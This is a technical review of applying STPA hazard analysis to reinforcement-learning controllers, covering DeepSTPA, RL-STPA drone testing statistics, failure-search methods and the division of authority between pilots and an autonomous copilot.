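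For the third step, Qi and colleagues divide the type "given when it leads to a hazard" into wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed commands. They then present five unsafe control actions:

| Unsafe control action, as DeepSTPA words it in substance | Where it arises |
|---|---|
| The reward function is incomplete | Environment preparation |
| The training settings are wrong | Training |
| The braking component does not provide the correct signal | Deployed system |
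| A convolutional layer scans its input too coarsely and extracts too little information | Inside the network |
| The estimated value of the best action differs from its true value | Inside the network |

Ordinary STPA can find the incorrect braking signal, and Qi and colleagues offer the two entries inside the network as explanations for it. In the fourth step, they give four reasons why the value estimate might be wrong: the model generalises poorly, the agent explores too much or too little, it needs too many samples, or it rarely receives a reward. The resulting safety requirements include more varied training data, a better balance of exploration, replay of past experience, and extra rewards to guide the agent.

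Much of this is general advice on RL. Chae and colleagues had already given their agent a replay memory. They had also added a second memory for collisions, the "trauma memory", because collisions were so rare in the ordinary memory that training was unstable. Each training update drew 32 experiences from the ordinary memory and 10 from the trauma memory. A bigger problem is that DeepSTPA's demonstration includes a fault in a convolutional layer, which the braking agent does not have. The agent's network takes 15 numbers as input and has only fully connected layers.

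The unsafe control actions are also worded too loosely to act on. Each one should specify a context, but "the reward function is incomplete" doesn't say what is missing or when it matters. The entries inside the network are arguably not control actions, because a layer passes on intermediate numbers and no one can say in advance which of them would be unsafe. These entries would fit better as causal factors in the fourth step. Modelling the developers is much better justified than modelling the layers.

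### More boxes, more findings

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for learning systems. Their comparison table rates STPA's identification of hazards and causes as partial and DeepSTPA's as comprehensive, though DeepSTPA takes more time and is more complex. They acknowledge that the higher rating is unsurprising, since a diagram with more control actions gives the analyst more places to look for unsafe ones. Enlarging the diagram in any way, even by adding irrelevant boxes, would do the same, so the number of findings can't show whether an analysis covers the causes that matter.

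The comparison has other weaknesses. The STPA baseline came from an earlier study of a basic braking system with sensors, a controller and actuators, so nobody applied both methods to the same agent. The developers also assigned the ratings themselves. A fairer test would give two teams the same agent and number of hours, then check their lists against failures that other engineers had found by experiment.

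Qi and colleagues also state that STPA cannot identify unsafe control actions such as an incomplete reward unless the diagram includes development. This is true of the third step, because a diagram without developers has no command for setting the reward. However, an analyst can still find the same cause in the fourth step. In their RL insulin pump study, Rismani and colleagues analysed the operating device separately from its design. They identified 17 unsafe control actions from the operating diagram, which contained the agent, the pump, the glucose monitor and the patient. The seven loss scenarios included "improper design of the reward function" and improper training.

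The separate design analysis treated the RL developer as the controller, with a doctor providing feedback. The developer's control actions were specifying the reward, building the training environment, choosing the agent's inputs, tuning its settings and deciding when and how to evaluate it. The analysis found that a reward might favour a quick fall in glucose over the patient's long-term health, and that the training environment might leave out underrepresented groups of patients. It attributed many of the flaws to missing clinical feedback. Modelling the developer replaced a vague cause with specific, preventable mistakes, which is better evidence for including training in the control structure than a longer list would be.

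### A reward team as controller

STAMP can include developers, since Leveson's model of a whole organisation already covers both design and use. Suppose one team sets the reward for the delivery drone from the previous section, chooses its training scenarios and decides when the policy is ready to fly. An analyst could add that team to the drone's control structure.

| Controller | Commands | Controlled process | Feedback |
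|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | Set the reward, set the scenarios, release the policy | Training program | Average reward and share of successful deliveries |
| Trained policy | Set motor power | Drone | Position and distance to obstacles |

One unsafe control action for the team is: "The development team gives the training program a reward with no term for separation when the delivery route passes between trees." It leads to the hazard that the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle:

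1. The agent earns a reward for a delivery and a penalty for hitting a tree. Passing 10 centimetres from a trunk costs it nothing.
2. A wider path takes ten time steps longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, this makes the delivery worth about 10 per cent less (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so training favours the close pass.
3. The simulator has no wind, so the close passes never end in a collision and every delivery succeeds.
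4. In a real forest, the policy steers the drone within 10 centimetres of a trunk, which is the hazard. A gust blows it into the tree, which is the loss.

The loss scenario has to explain why the team left the term out. Perhaps the team's process model included the assumption that a drone must be keeping a safe distance if it never hits a tree. The success rate gave it no reason to doubt this. The analyst can then write two constraints: the reward must penalise any separation below 0.25 metres, and the training program must report the smallest separation for every flight.

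The most productive question in STPA is how a controller's model of the process is wrong. This is hard to answer for a learned policy, but the analyst can answer it for a development team by interviewing the engineers and reading their design notes. Adding the team to the diagram therefore makes the question usable again, although the answers only explain how the policy came about, not how it will act in a given situation.

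Senczyszyn and colleagues found a similar problem with the real research drone, whose trained policy broke the minimum separation several times while passing a cluster of three trees in still air. They changed the reward to penalise this. They also judged that the training scenarios had included too little disturbance, so they added stages of 3 million time steps at each of several wind levels. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025) reports that adding wind to training raised the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent. This is good evidence that the choice of scenarios had caused many of the failures. It doesn't show that the new reward kept the drone far enough from trees, because a flight can succeed while breaking the minimum separation.

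Senczyszyn and colleagues feed their findings back into training, but they do not model whoever sets the reward as a controller. With their method, a team corrects a bad reward without examining why it chose that reward, so it could make the same mistake on its next drone.

Nobody can reliably predict a policy from its reward, so almost any reward the reward team chooses could be unsafe in some context. The list of unsafe control actions could therefore grow without end. An analyst can limit it by asking, for each hazard, whether the reward penalises it, whether the training scenarios can produce it and whether the evaluation measures it. This gives nine questions for the drone's three hazards.

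### Hazard contribution modes

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, work in the opposite direction. They start from the output of a learned component and classify the ways in which it can put the whole system in a hazardous state. An output is accurate if it is close enough to the best one according to the component's objective, which in RL means the action with the highest reward. It is expected if it matches what engineers required and saw during validation. Combining these two properties gives four modes:

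| Mode | Example | Possible cause in development |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance from lane markings that are no longer valid | The training data left out temporary and removed markings |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane | The developers did not account for the effect of such errors on safety |
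| Unexpected and accurate | An RL-controlled aircraft avoids a head-on collision by banking left, but the rules require both aircraft to bank right | Training or validation covered too few kinds of encounter |
| Unexpected with error | A car's detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background | Validation missed a rare case |

An output can be accurate and still hazardous. The drone's close pass is accurate because no other path earns as much reward, and more training with the same reward would only make the agent better at it. If the drone instead hits a tree because it turns too weakly in a crosswind, that is an error, and more training in wind may well help. The team can often distinguish these cases by running the hazardous path and a safe one in the simulator. If the hazardous path earns more, the reward needs to change. This comparison only covers the paths the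 team thinks to try, and for a complex task nobody knows which action is best.

Smith and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to prevent expected modes largely through better data, objectives and testing, but that unexpected modes are more likely to need monitors and backup systems during operation. They present the modes as a guide to thinking and illustrate them with examples, but do not test them on a real system.

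The modes do not replace a control structure that includes training, because they leave out interactions between components and do not identify who made the decision behind a bad output. After finding an unsafe command by the policy, an analyst could use the modes in the fourth step of STPA to decide whether to examine the team's choice of reward, its scenarios or its tests. In the bank-left example, the mode points to the reward or the range of training encounters. Under STPA, the analyst would then ask why the team had not included the right-of-way rule.

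### Simulators and independent testers

A development team depends on its simulator for most of its feedback, so an error in the simulator can mislead both the agent and the people training it. Recent work deals with this only in part. Senczyszyn and colleagues assume that their simulation is faithful and list this assumption as a limitation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents a six-stage method, from safety requirements to deployment, that requires developers to show that a simulator reproduces real dynamics and covers the operating environment. But the paper's example, which uses HAZOP instead of STPA to find hazards, also assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly.

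One good way to improve the feedback is to have a separate team write a verification plan that the developers cannot see while they build the system. In one example, a delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects, and the vehicle passed, with a success rate of 60.2 per cent and an average of 15.9 time steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials that began close to an obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6 per cent and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed both requirements. With 250 trials, the small drop in success could be due to chance, but the time in unsafe zones rose by almost half.

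The same example shows why someone else should also check the reward. As printed, the formula subtracts −10 for a collision, which adds 10 to the agent's reward. The vehicle hit the obstacle in fewer than 8 per cent of the developers' trials, so the program probably had the sign right.

An STPA analyst can account for the simulator by analysing the development team's command to release a policy. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) analyses a similar command for a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. Data scientists can switch the chatbot to a new language model, and one unsafe control action is upgrading before they have analysed the new version thoroughly. In the loss scenario, they rely on the new model's improvements without checking how it works with the service that supplies the trail data. The equivalent unsafe control action for the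 drone is "the development team releases the policy when the simulated motors respond faster than the real ones". The simulator can't provide the feedback needed to prevent this, so the team has to measure the delay on a real drone and reproduce it in the simulator before training the policy it intends to release.

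## Testing a trained policy for unsafe control actions

The third step of STPA is hard to apply to a policy whose output is a stream of motor settings. Suppose an RL policy flies a drone by setting the power of four motors fifty times a second. If the drone approaches a tree at 5 metres per second from 5 metres away, the policy sends 50 commands, or 200 numbers, before the drone reaches the tree. No single command means "avoid the obstacle", because avoidance depends on the whole sequence. The same four power levels could be part of a swerve at one moment and level flight at another.

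The four types of unsafe control action (UCA) assume a command that the controller can give or withhold. This policy always sends a command, so "not given" has no literal meaning, and nothing in the stream of commands marks where avoidance begins or ends.

In RL-STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a stretch of behaviour as the command. The analyst examines recorded flights to find when "obstacle avoidance" is missing, unnecessary, late or too weak. The researchers consider "unsafe agent actions" a more suitable name but keep the standard term, "unsafe control actions".

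### The steps of RL-STPA

The analyst defines losses and hazards as in ordinary STPA, then divides the mission into subtasks, mainly by phase. The analyst can also divide it by grouping situations in which the network shows similar internal activity, or by asking experts where the task naturally splits. Engineers use these divisions only for testing. The agent still learns the whole mission at once, because separate training could lose strategies that span several phases.

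The agent trains in a simulator that varies its conditions at random and is then tested on each subtask. The record of each test flight includes whether the agent succeeded and safety measures such as its closest approach to an obstacle and its highest acceleration. The analyst writes unsafe control actions (UCAs) for each subtask and checks the flight records to see which ones occur.

An STPA analyst normally finds loss scenarios by reasoning from the control structure. In RL-STPA, engineers instead disturb the agent and observe its behavior. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest adding noise to the sensors, hiding up to half the field of view, delaying sensor data by up to five frames, and making the actuators noisy or slow. They also suggest testing with fog, moving obstacles and winds of up to 40 miles an hour.

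Seven disturbances at six levels each give 279,936 combinations, and running each one 20 times would take about 5.6 million flights. The researchers therefore propose sampling the important regions more heavily. Their drone study varies only the wind and the arrangement of trees.

The engineers use the results to set operating limits, such as a maximum wind speed, and to change the training. They then retrain the agent and retest the subtasks until the agent meets the safety criteria.

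### The drone study

The simulated drone is modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a very small quadcopter, and carries a laser scanner, GPS and motion sensors. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained it for 20 million time steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. They divided successful flights into three subtasks: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

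The published results cover obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts at a fixed distance from an obstacle and must reach the same distance on the other side. The team wrote four UCAs for this subtask. The right-hand column of the table adds invented rules that an engineer could apply to a flight log. They assume that the drone flies at 5 metres per second, must move half a metre sideways to clear a tree, and can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared. This movement takes half a second (√(2 × 0.5 / 4) = 0.5), so the drone must start moving sideways at least 2.5 metres before the tree.

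| Type | UCA in the drone study, in substance | Invented rule for a flight log |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not avoid a critical obstacle as it approaches | The drone holds its course until it is within 0.25 m of the tree |
| Given | The agent performs avoidance with no obstacle present | The drone swerves at full strength with nothing within 10 m |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent avoids the obstacle too late to do so safely | The drone has not begun to move sideways 2.5 m before the tree |
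| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent avoids the obstacle too weakly to keep a safe distance | The drone begins in time but still passes within 0.25 m |

An analyst could have written the team's four UCAs before the drone flew. The analyst can learn from the flights which ones this policy commits and under what conditions, but only if phrases like "sufficient time" are defined precisely enough to measure. The table's last row is also misclassified. It describes weak avoidance, which is a matter of strength, and Leveson and Thomas treat strength as a variety of "given". A drone that starts a good swerve but turns back before passing the tree would fit the last type better, and the table has no entry for it.

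With a single tree and no wind, the agent succeeded in every run. With a cluster of three trees it succeeded in 90 per cent. The team then tested five levels of wind:

| Wind speed (m/s) | Reported success | Successes, assuming 20 runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 83–100% |
| 2.25 | 100% | 20 | 83–100% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 19 | 75–100% |
| 9 | 55% | 11 | 32–77% |
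| 18 | 40% | 8 | 19–64% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the agent was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its original training, with obstacles of constant size and winds of up to 4.5 metres per second.

### What twenty runs can show

The paper reports 20 runs each for the still-air baseline, the three-tree cluster and the single tree in the 9-metre wind, but gives no run count for the other wind levels. The intervals in the table assume 20 runs throughout because every percentage is a multiple of five, which is consistent with that number.

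A perfect score over 20 runs allows for a surprisingly high failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. This probability drops to 5 per cent when:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 14 per cent. A drone that crashed on one flight in seven would still get a perfect score in about one such test in twenty. The intervals in the table are two-sided, with 2.5 per cent at each end, so they are slightly wider. For 20 successes in 20 runs, the lower limit on the success rate is 83.2 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, reports the same figure.

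The fall from 20 successes in still air to 11 in the 9 m/s wind is almost certainly real. If the wind made no difference, the chance of all nine failures falling in the windy runs would be less than one in a thousand. The other comparisons are much weaker. The intervals for 9 and 18 m/s overlap too much to tell whether the stronger wind is worse. The two failures at the three-tree cluster could also be chance, since two failures spread at random over 40 runs would both fall in the cluster's 20 runs about a quarter of the time. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 runs for each policy.

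Even these intervals are valid only if the runs are independent samples of the conditions the drone will meet. Twenty flights past one tree from the same starting distance are so similar that they provide little evidence about an approach at a different speed or angle. The runs also test only one trained policy, and retraining with a different random seed could produce a policy with other weaknesses.

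The limit of 4.5 metres per second has the least support. One failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22 per cent, by the same one-sided standard. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, a team needs 59 runs with no failures, or 93 runs with only one. To have that confidence for all five wind levels together, it needs about 90 runs without a failure at each level. A simulator can usually do this many runs easily, so there is little reason to stop at 20.

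GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning in *CORE-RL* to policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. They ran each policy 10,000 times under each set of conditions and accepted it only where the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5 per cent. One simulated car's policy failed in 4.6 per cent of runs, but they rejected it because the bound was 5.1 per cent. They also made the bound more conservative to account for the number of conditions tested, since a policy that is tested many times is more likely to pass a test by luck. A drone team could set its wind limit at the highest wind speed where the bound stays below an agreed failure rate.

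### When a successful flight contains a hazard

The drone reached its target in all 20 baseline runs, but it also came within 0.25 metres of the tree. This breached the minimum separation, the first hazard on the study's list. Senczyszyn and colleagues note the breach, say it did not lead to a loss scenario, and still judge the agent safe under those conditions.

This conflicts with STPA's worst-case definition of a hazard. A drone that passes 10 centimetres from a trunk in still air avoids a collision only because conditions are favourable. The deployment limit permits winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, which could push the drone into the trunk. The one failure at that wind speed may have happened this way, although the paper does not describe it.

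To defend the verdict on the grounds that 0.25 metres includes a generous margin, the team should justify a smaller distance, change the hazard to match and test against the new figure. It kept the original figure and later changed the reward to penalise breaches, which suggests that it did regard them as a problem. The drone's second safety constraint requires the system to detect a breach and prevent a collision, perhaps with a separate monitor that can override the policy, but the study does not test this constraint either.

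The team's own presentation of the work gives a different account. In slides from September 2025, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, describe the baseline as maintaining the minimum separation. The baseline may have changed between the slides and the paper, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. A table of the smallest separation in each run would settle the question. The team tracked this measure and even devised a penalty for it, which in the paper's notation is:

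$$\text{Penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

Here d_thresh is the required separation and d_lidar is the distance the laser scanner measures. With a threshold of 0.25 metres, the penalty is 0 at the threshold, −3 at 0.1 metres and −5 on contact. The paper reports success rates but no penalties or distances.

GS and colleagues' experiments show that an agent can complete its task reliably and still behave unsafely. They count a run as a failure if the agent does not complete its task or if it exceeds a safety limit. A simulated car trained with PPO completed its task in all 10,000 runs but exceeded the limit in 19.5 per cent of them. A four-legged robot trained with another algorithm failed its task in only 1.5 per cent of runs but exceeded the limit in 99.8 per cent. The limit was fairly lenient, because it allowed a certain amount of unsafe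 behaviour in every run.

If the drone team counted this way, every baseline flight with a breach would be a failure. The paper doesn't say how many flights had a breach, so the share without a hazard could be anywhere from zero to 19 in 20. The choice of measure matters because RL-STPA stops when the agent meets the safety criteria. A team whose only criterion is the success rate would stop at the baseline, with the hazard still present.

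### From failures to causes

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures in the 9-metre wind mainly to the drone's avoidance being sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. A loss scenario must also include the reason for this behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that they can find statistical correlations between conditions and failures but have only a limited understanding of the network's decisions.

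Retraining can provide some of the missing evidence because it works as an experiment. For example, success rose from 55 to 95 per cent after the team added wind to training. This result appears only in the slides, because the paper omits it for lack of space. If both figures come from 20 runs, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the rise. But the slides don't give the number of runs, and they label the 55 per cent condition "heavy wind", whereas in the paper it is medium wind. It is therefore unclear whether the retrained drone flew in winds of 9 or 18 metres per second.

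Wind may not have been the only change. Four windy stages of 3 million time steps each would add 12 million steps to the original 20 million, and the retraining in the paper also included the new penalty for flying too close. If the improved policy had all three changes, the team could separate their effects by training a second copy for the same number of extra steps in still air, and a third with wind but the old reward. Without such a comparison, wind remains the most plausible explanation for the improvement, but how much it contributed is unknown.

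Some failures may come from outside the policy. In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) flew a real 50-gram quadcopter through gates in winds of up to 3.5 metres per second. An RL planner chose the drone's velocity, and a conventional controller turned that into motor commands. The drone succeeded in 94.6 per cent of cases with a controller designed to reject gusts quickly, and in 36.0 per cent with a standard controller. An analyst who saw only the standard controller's result might have blamed the planner and recommended more training.

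The test may also have been impossible to pass. The drone's operating requirements limit its speed to 15 metres per second, but the strongest wind was 18 metres per second. If the limit applies to speed through the air, the drone can't make headway against that wind under any policy. It succeeded in 40 per cent of runs, so the task was sometimes possible, perhaps because of the wind's direction. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a test as valid only if some sequence of actions can pass it, and they checked that the hardest tests in their study were solvable. A drone team could run a similar check by flying other controllers in the same wind. The test software in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) automatically raises the gusts until a controller fails, so engineers can compare the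 limits of several controllers.

The choice of subtasks limits what the tests can find, and Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that this choice depends heavily on expertise. Because they derived the subtasks from successful flights, anything that happens only in unsuccessful ones is likely to be missing. Their third hazard is that the drone fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre, yet none of the three subtasks is recovery. Separate tests can also miss problems at the boundary between phases. A test that starts with the drone upright and at a fixed distance gives little evidence of how it will behave when it leaves the previous phase tilted and too fast. Running the complete mission as well, and starting some subtask tests from the states in which the previous phase ended, would reduce this problem.

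The researchers also state that RL-STPA can't guarantee finding every loss scenario. This is a weak reason to reject it, because ordinary STPA has the same limitation. A better reason for caution is that a table of success rates looks more complete than a list of scenarios, even when the table covers only two of a dozen possible disturbances.

### Using an agent to find loss scenarios

The similarly named *STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) uses RL for a different purpose. It trains an agent to help analyse a conventional system, the screen doors between a station platform and the track. The agent is a tool for the fourth step of STPA and will never operate the doors.

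Human analysts first identified the hazards and unsafe control actions. The researchers then built a model in which the doors had four positions, the train had three states, and an obstacle was either present or absent. This gave 24 situations, each paired with the commands Open and Close to make 48 combinations, half of them hazardous. The agent earned a reward for each safe command. After training it for 1,000 episodes, the researchers ran it for another 1,000 and recorded every path that ended in a hazard.

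The analysis produced 38 loss scenarios from 4 hazards and 11 unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the train is stopped at the platform with its doors fully open. As the train gets ready to leave, the controller gives the Open command again instead of Close.

This path shows how the doors reached the hazard, but not why a real controller would give the wrong command. In the simulation, the agent gives it because it chooses its actions partly at random. The researchers also rank the hazards by frequency, and the most frequent, at 38 per cent, is failure to close the doors before departure. That figure depends on which mistakes the agent still made after training and on how often the simulator produced an obstacle, so it is a poor guide to how often hazards would occur at a real station.

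An analyst could check 48 combinations by hand, and Chang and colleagues accept that the method needs trials on larger systems. Finding hazards in those systems may be difficult because the agent is rewarded for staying safe, so it encounters hazards less often as it improves.

### Searching for rare failures

Other methods look for failures directly, and they become more useful as the policy gets better. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Random testing would need about 2,800 runs to find one failure and 280,000 to find a hundred. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that random testing found no failures in a commercial self-driving truck system, while two methods that learn where to look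 found some.

The easiest way to choose tests is to use knowledge of the task. Lin and colleagues begin with the situations that should be hardest, such as a pole that is already falling when the agent has to balance it, and spread the remaining tests evenly. They tried this on four agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. Random testing took an average of about 490 to 2,180 tests to find a first failure, depending on the agent, and their method took about 63 to 525. On one task, a method that followed the agent's rewards needed only 96 tests, while theirs needed 444. On the pole-balancing task, however, every successful run earns the same reward, so rewards don't show which runs came close to failing. For the delivery drone, an analyst could take the hardest situations from the contexts in the UCA table, such as a tree that comes into view late while the drone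 is flying in a crosswind.

A more elaborate approach predicts failures from the agent's own training records. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model, a network that predicts how the agent and its surroundings will behave from one step to the next. The model can play through thousands of possible tests without running the simulator. *DreamTest* then runs the 50 most suspicious ones in the simulator to see which fail. For an agent that parks a car, the best version found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 runs, compared with 11.2 for the best earlier prediction method and 0.5 for random testing. For a self-driving model car, it found 12.2 compared with 6.8. Its lead on a walking robot was small enough to be due to chance.

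Xu and colleagues also corrected two errors in how researchers count failures, and both corrections apply to RL-STPA. The first error is to count failures by earlier versions of an agent, which remain in the training records, as failures of the finished agent. When the researchers reran most of the recorded parking tests with the finished agent, the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent. After retraining, a drone team should likewise rerun its old failures before treating them as current. The second error is to count the same failure more than once. One search on the model car produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures already in the records.

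Counting distinct failures is harder than removing duplicates, because ten slightly different starting positions can lead to the same crash. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) search for tests that are both likely to fail and different from one another. In a self-driving task, they found up to 83 per cent more unique failures than an earlier tool that looked only for likely failures. Variety matters more to an STPA analyst than the total, since each kind of failure may need its own loss scenario. Xu and colleagues group failures by the agent's path, but caution that these groups are only a proxy for distinct causes.

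A search also distorts the failure rate, because it chooses bad conditions. If half of a drone's tests take place in storms and half of those fail, the drone would not necessarily fail a quarter of its deliveries. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each failure by how common its conditions are in normal use divided by how common they are in the tests. If storms make up 1 in 1,000 real flights but half of the tests, each failure in a storm counts as 0.002 of a failure. Any error in the estimate of how often storms occur carries over into the corrected failure rate.

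Failures in a simulator may not happen in reality. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that combines simulations that are easy to run with a small number of tests on the target system. After each test on the target, the method corrects its prediction of where the target will fail next. In driving, robot-arm and walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

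Senczyszyn and colleagues list adaptive testing as future work for RL-STPA. STPA can in turn supply the definition of failure that these searches need. A search for collisions would miss a drone that passes 10 centimetres from a tree, but a definition of failure based on the hazard would include it.

The analyst still has to turn each failure into a loss scenario. *Leveraging Simulation and Automation for STPA* (2026), a set of workshop slides, shows how this can begin in an ordinary analysis. An aircraft's cruise mode has a five-second delay in its logic. The analyst asks what would happen if a gust of wind came during the delay, and whether the pilot could detect it. Simulating the gust produces a hazard, which may be the start of a loss scenario. The analyst knew about the delay from reading the control algorithm, but with a learned policy, an engineer would have to vary the timing of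 the gust over many runs to discover that the policy had a vulnerable moment.

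## Tracking authority among pilots, learning agents and safety systems

In the RL-STPA study, the learning controller was the only one commanding the simulated drone. Other learning controllers will share an aircraft with a pilot, an autopilot and perhaps a safety monitor, all of which can command the same equipment. The analyst then has to work out which of them has authority, meaning the right to command a process or override another controller. A controller may be able to issue a command without having the authority to do so. The autonomous copilot in the landing-gear study by Alves and colleagues can raise the gear at any time by sending a message over the aircraft's network, but whether it should depends on what the pilot is doing and why.

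A control structure shows authority by fixed vertical position. This works for air traffic control, pilot and autopilot, whose order seldom changes during a flight, but not for two controllers that may each overrule the other under different conditions. If the analyst draws the pilot above the copilot, the copilot's override becomes an upward command. The Finnish research organisation VTT rules this out by defining a controller as an element that sends commands "to a controller with less authority or to a controlled process". Drawing the pilot and copilot side by side shows that both can move the landing gear, but not which one should prevail when they disagree.

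A high position in the control diagram can also overstate a controller's authority. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives the example of an operator at the top of the diagram who supervises a fleet of drones and approves the plans that a fleet controller proposes. The UCA is that the operator approves a plan too late, when it no longer meets the mission's objectives. In the loss scenario, the fleet controller sets the pace by updating its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing the next version.

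According to Alves and colleagues, aviation currently relies on automation passing authority to a human when something goes wrong. With only one pilot on board, the pilot may be the source of the problem, and authority may have to pass from the pilot to the automation instead.

### When to question the pilot and when to override

Alves and colleagues propose questioning a pilot who distrusts a sensor but overriding one who is incapacitated or malicious. This rule is hard to apply in practice. Suppose the airspeed sensor shows a speed too high to lower the gear safely. The pilot compares it with other instruments, decides it has failed and lowers the gear. The copilot still has the high airspeed in its process model, so it raises the gear again. Both are acting sensibly on the information they have, but the aircraft could reach the runway with its gear half extended.

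The copilot needs to tell this pilot apart from others who call for a different response:

| The pilot's real situation | What the copilot observes at first | What the copilot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a failed sensor | A gear command that conflicts with the sensor | Question the command and leave the gear alone |
| Means harm | A gear command that conflicts with the sensor | Override |
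| Is incapacitated | No command when one is due | Take over |

The first two rows have the same observation but require opposite actions. An RL policy chooses its actions from its observations, so training can't separate these cases unless the copilot receives more information, for example by asking the pilot. For speed brakes, Alves and colleagues sketch a requirement that if the pilot asks for them at too high an airspeed, the copilot replies that this could be hazardous and asks whether the pilot is sure. They leave open whether the pilot can then insist.

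The control structure doesn't show how long the copilot needs to question the pilot. If the gear takes 15 seconds to extend and the aircraft is 40 seconds from touchdown, the copilot has 25 seconds to ask, wait for an answer and decide. A copilot that waits longer is less likely to overrule a competent pilot, but more likely to land with the gear up if the pilot is incapacitated. The analyst should therefore write both UCAs, "the copilot gives Raise while the pilot is correctly lowering the gear for landing" and "the copilot does not give Lower while the pilot is incapacitated on final approach". STPA can identify both, but it can't determine the waiting time that balances them.

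Departures from procedure are an unreliable sign of bad intent. Alves and colleagues regard the pilot Sully's landing on the Hudson River as the safest action available, and ask how far a machine should be free to go beyond procedures in the same way. The converse problem seems just as serious, since a copilot that treated every unusual manoeuvre as an attack might have tried to prevent that landing.

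Their report also states that a human must be able to override automated functions in an emergency. This conflicts with letting the copilot override a malicious pilot, unless someone or something other than the pilot decides what counts as an emergency. A designer could give that decision to the ground, a second person on board or the copilot itself, but each choice adds a controller or command for the analyst to examine.

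### Four problems of authority

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 MIT dissertation, extends STPA to cover four authority problems that occur in teams: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. The table uses these words in their ordinary sense and illustrates them with invented examples from the landing-gear cockpit.

| Problem | Meaning | Example |
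|---|---|---|
| Gap | Nobody exercises authority over something that needs a command | The pilot expects the copilot to lower the gear, while the copilot waits for an instruction |
| Overlap | Two controllers exercise authority over the same thing | The pilot lowers the gear and the copilot raises it |
| Transfer | Authority changes hands at a bad moment or incompletely | The pilot hands over the landing checklist halfway through, and the copilot assumes that the gear is already down |
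| Mismatch | A controller's authority does not fit its responsibility | The copilot is responsible for having the aircraft ready to land, but only the pilot may move the gear |

An analyst can express all of these in ordinary STPA by including the other controller in the context. For example, the gap becomes "the pilot does not give Lower while the copilot is waiting for an instruction". But an analyst who works through the pilot's commands and then the copilot's has no particular reason to think of that context. Kopeikin's extension, STPA-Teaming, prompts the analyst to consider it.

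### STPA-Teaming step by step

STPA-Teaming keeps STPA's four steps and its definitions of losses and hazards. Its first addition is a description of how the controllers relate to one another, which Kopeikin and colleagues divide into seven dimensions. The last column applies these dimensions to the cockpit with an autonomous copilot.

| Dimension | Possible values | Pilot and autonomous copilot |
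|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Human with human, human with machine, machine with machine | Human with machine |
| Hierarchy | Supervisor and subordinate, peers, or a mixture | A mixture, since each may sometimes overrule the other |
| Intent | Cooperative, adversarial or mixed | Cooperative, unless the pilot means harm |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | Connected, unless the link fails |
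| Exchange of information | Messages, observation only, or prediction only | Messages and observation |
| Roles | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc | Dynamic |
| Origin | Designed together or first meeting in the field | Partly both, since pilots train for the system but crews change |

The framework then lists nine collaborative dynamics, or ways that controllers work together. Four directly concern authority. In shared authority, two controllers can give the same command. In a transfer of authority, one controller hands control of a command to the other. In dynamic authority, the division of commands between controllers changes during operation, and in dynamic hierarchy, the supervisory relationships between them change.

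The other five dynamics affect whether controllers can use their authority well. Lateral coordination is between controllers on the same level, such as the ACAS-X collision-avoidance computers on two aircraft. Controllers can also help close each other's control loops, as when a copilot reads out a value the pilot needs. Cognitive alignment is the agreement between the controllers' models of the situation. The team's membership may change, and so may the connections between its members.

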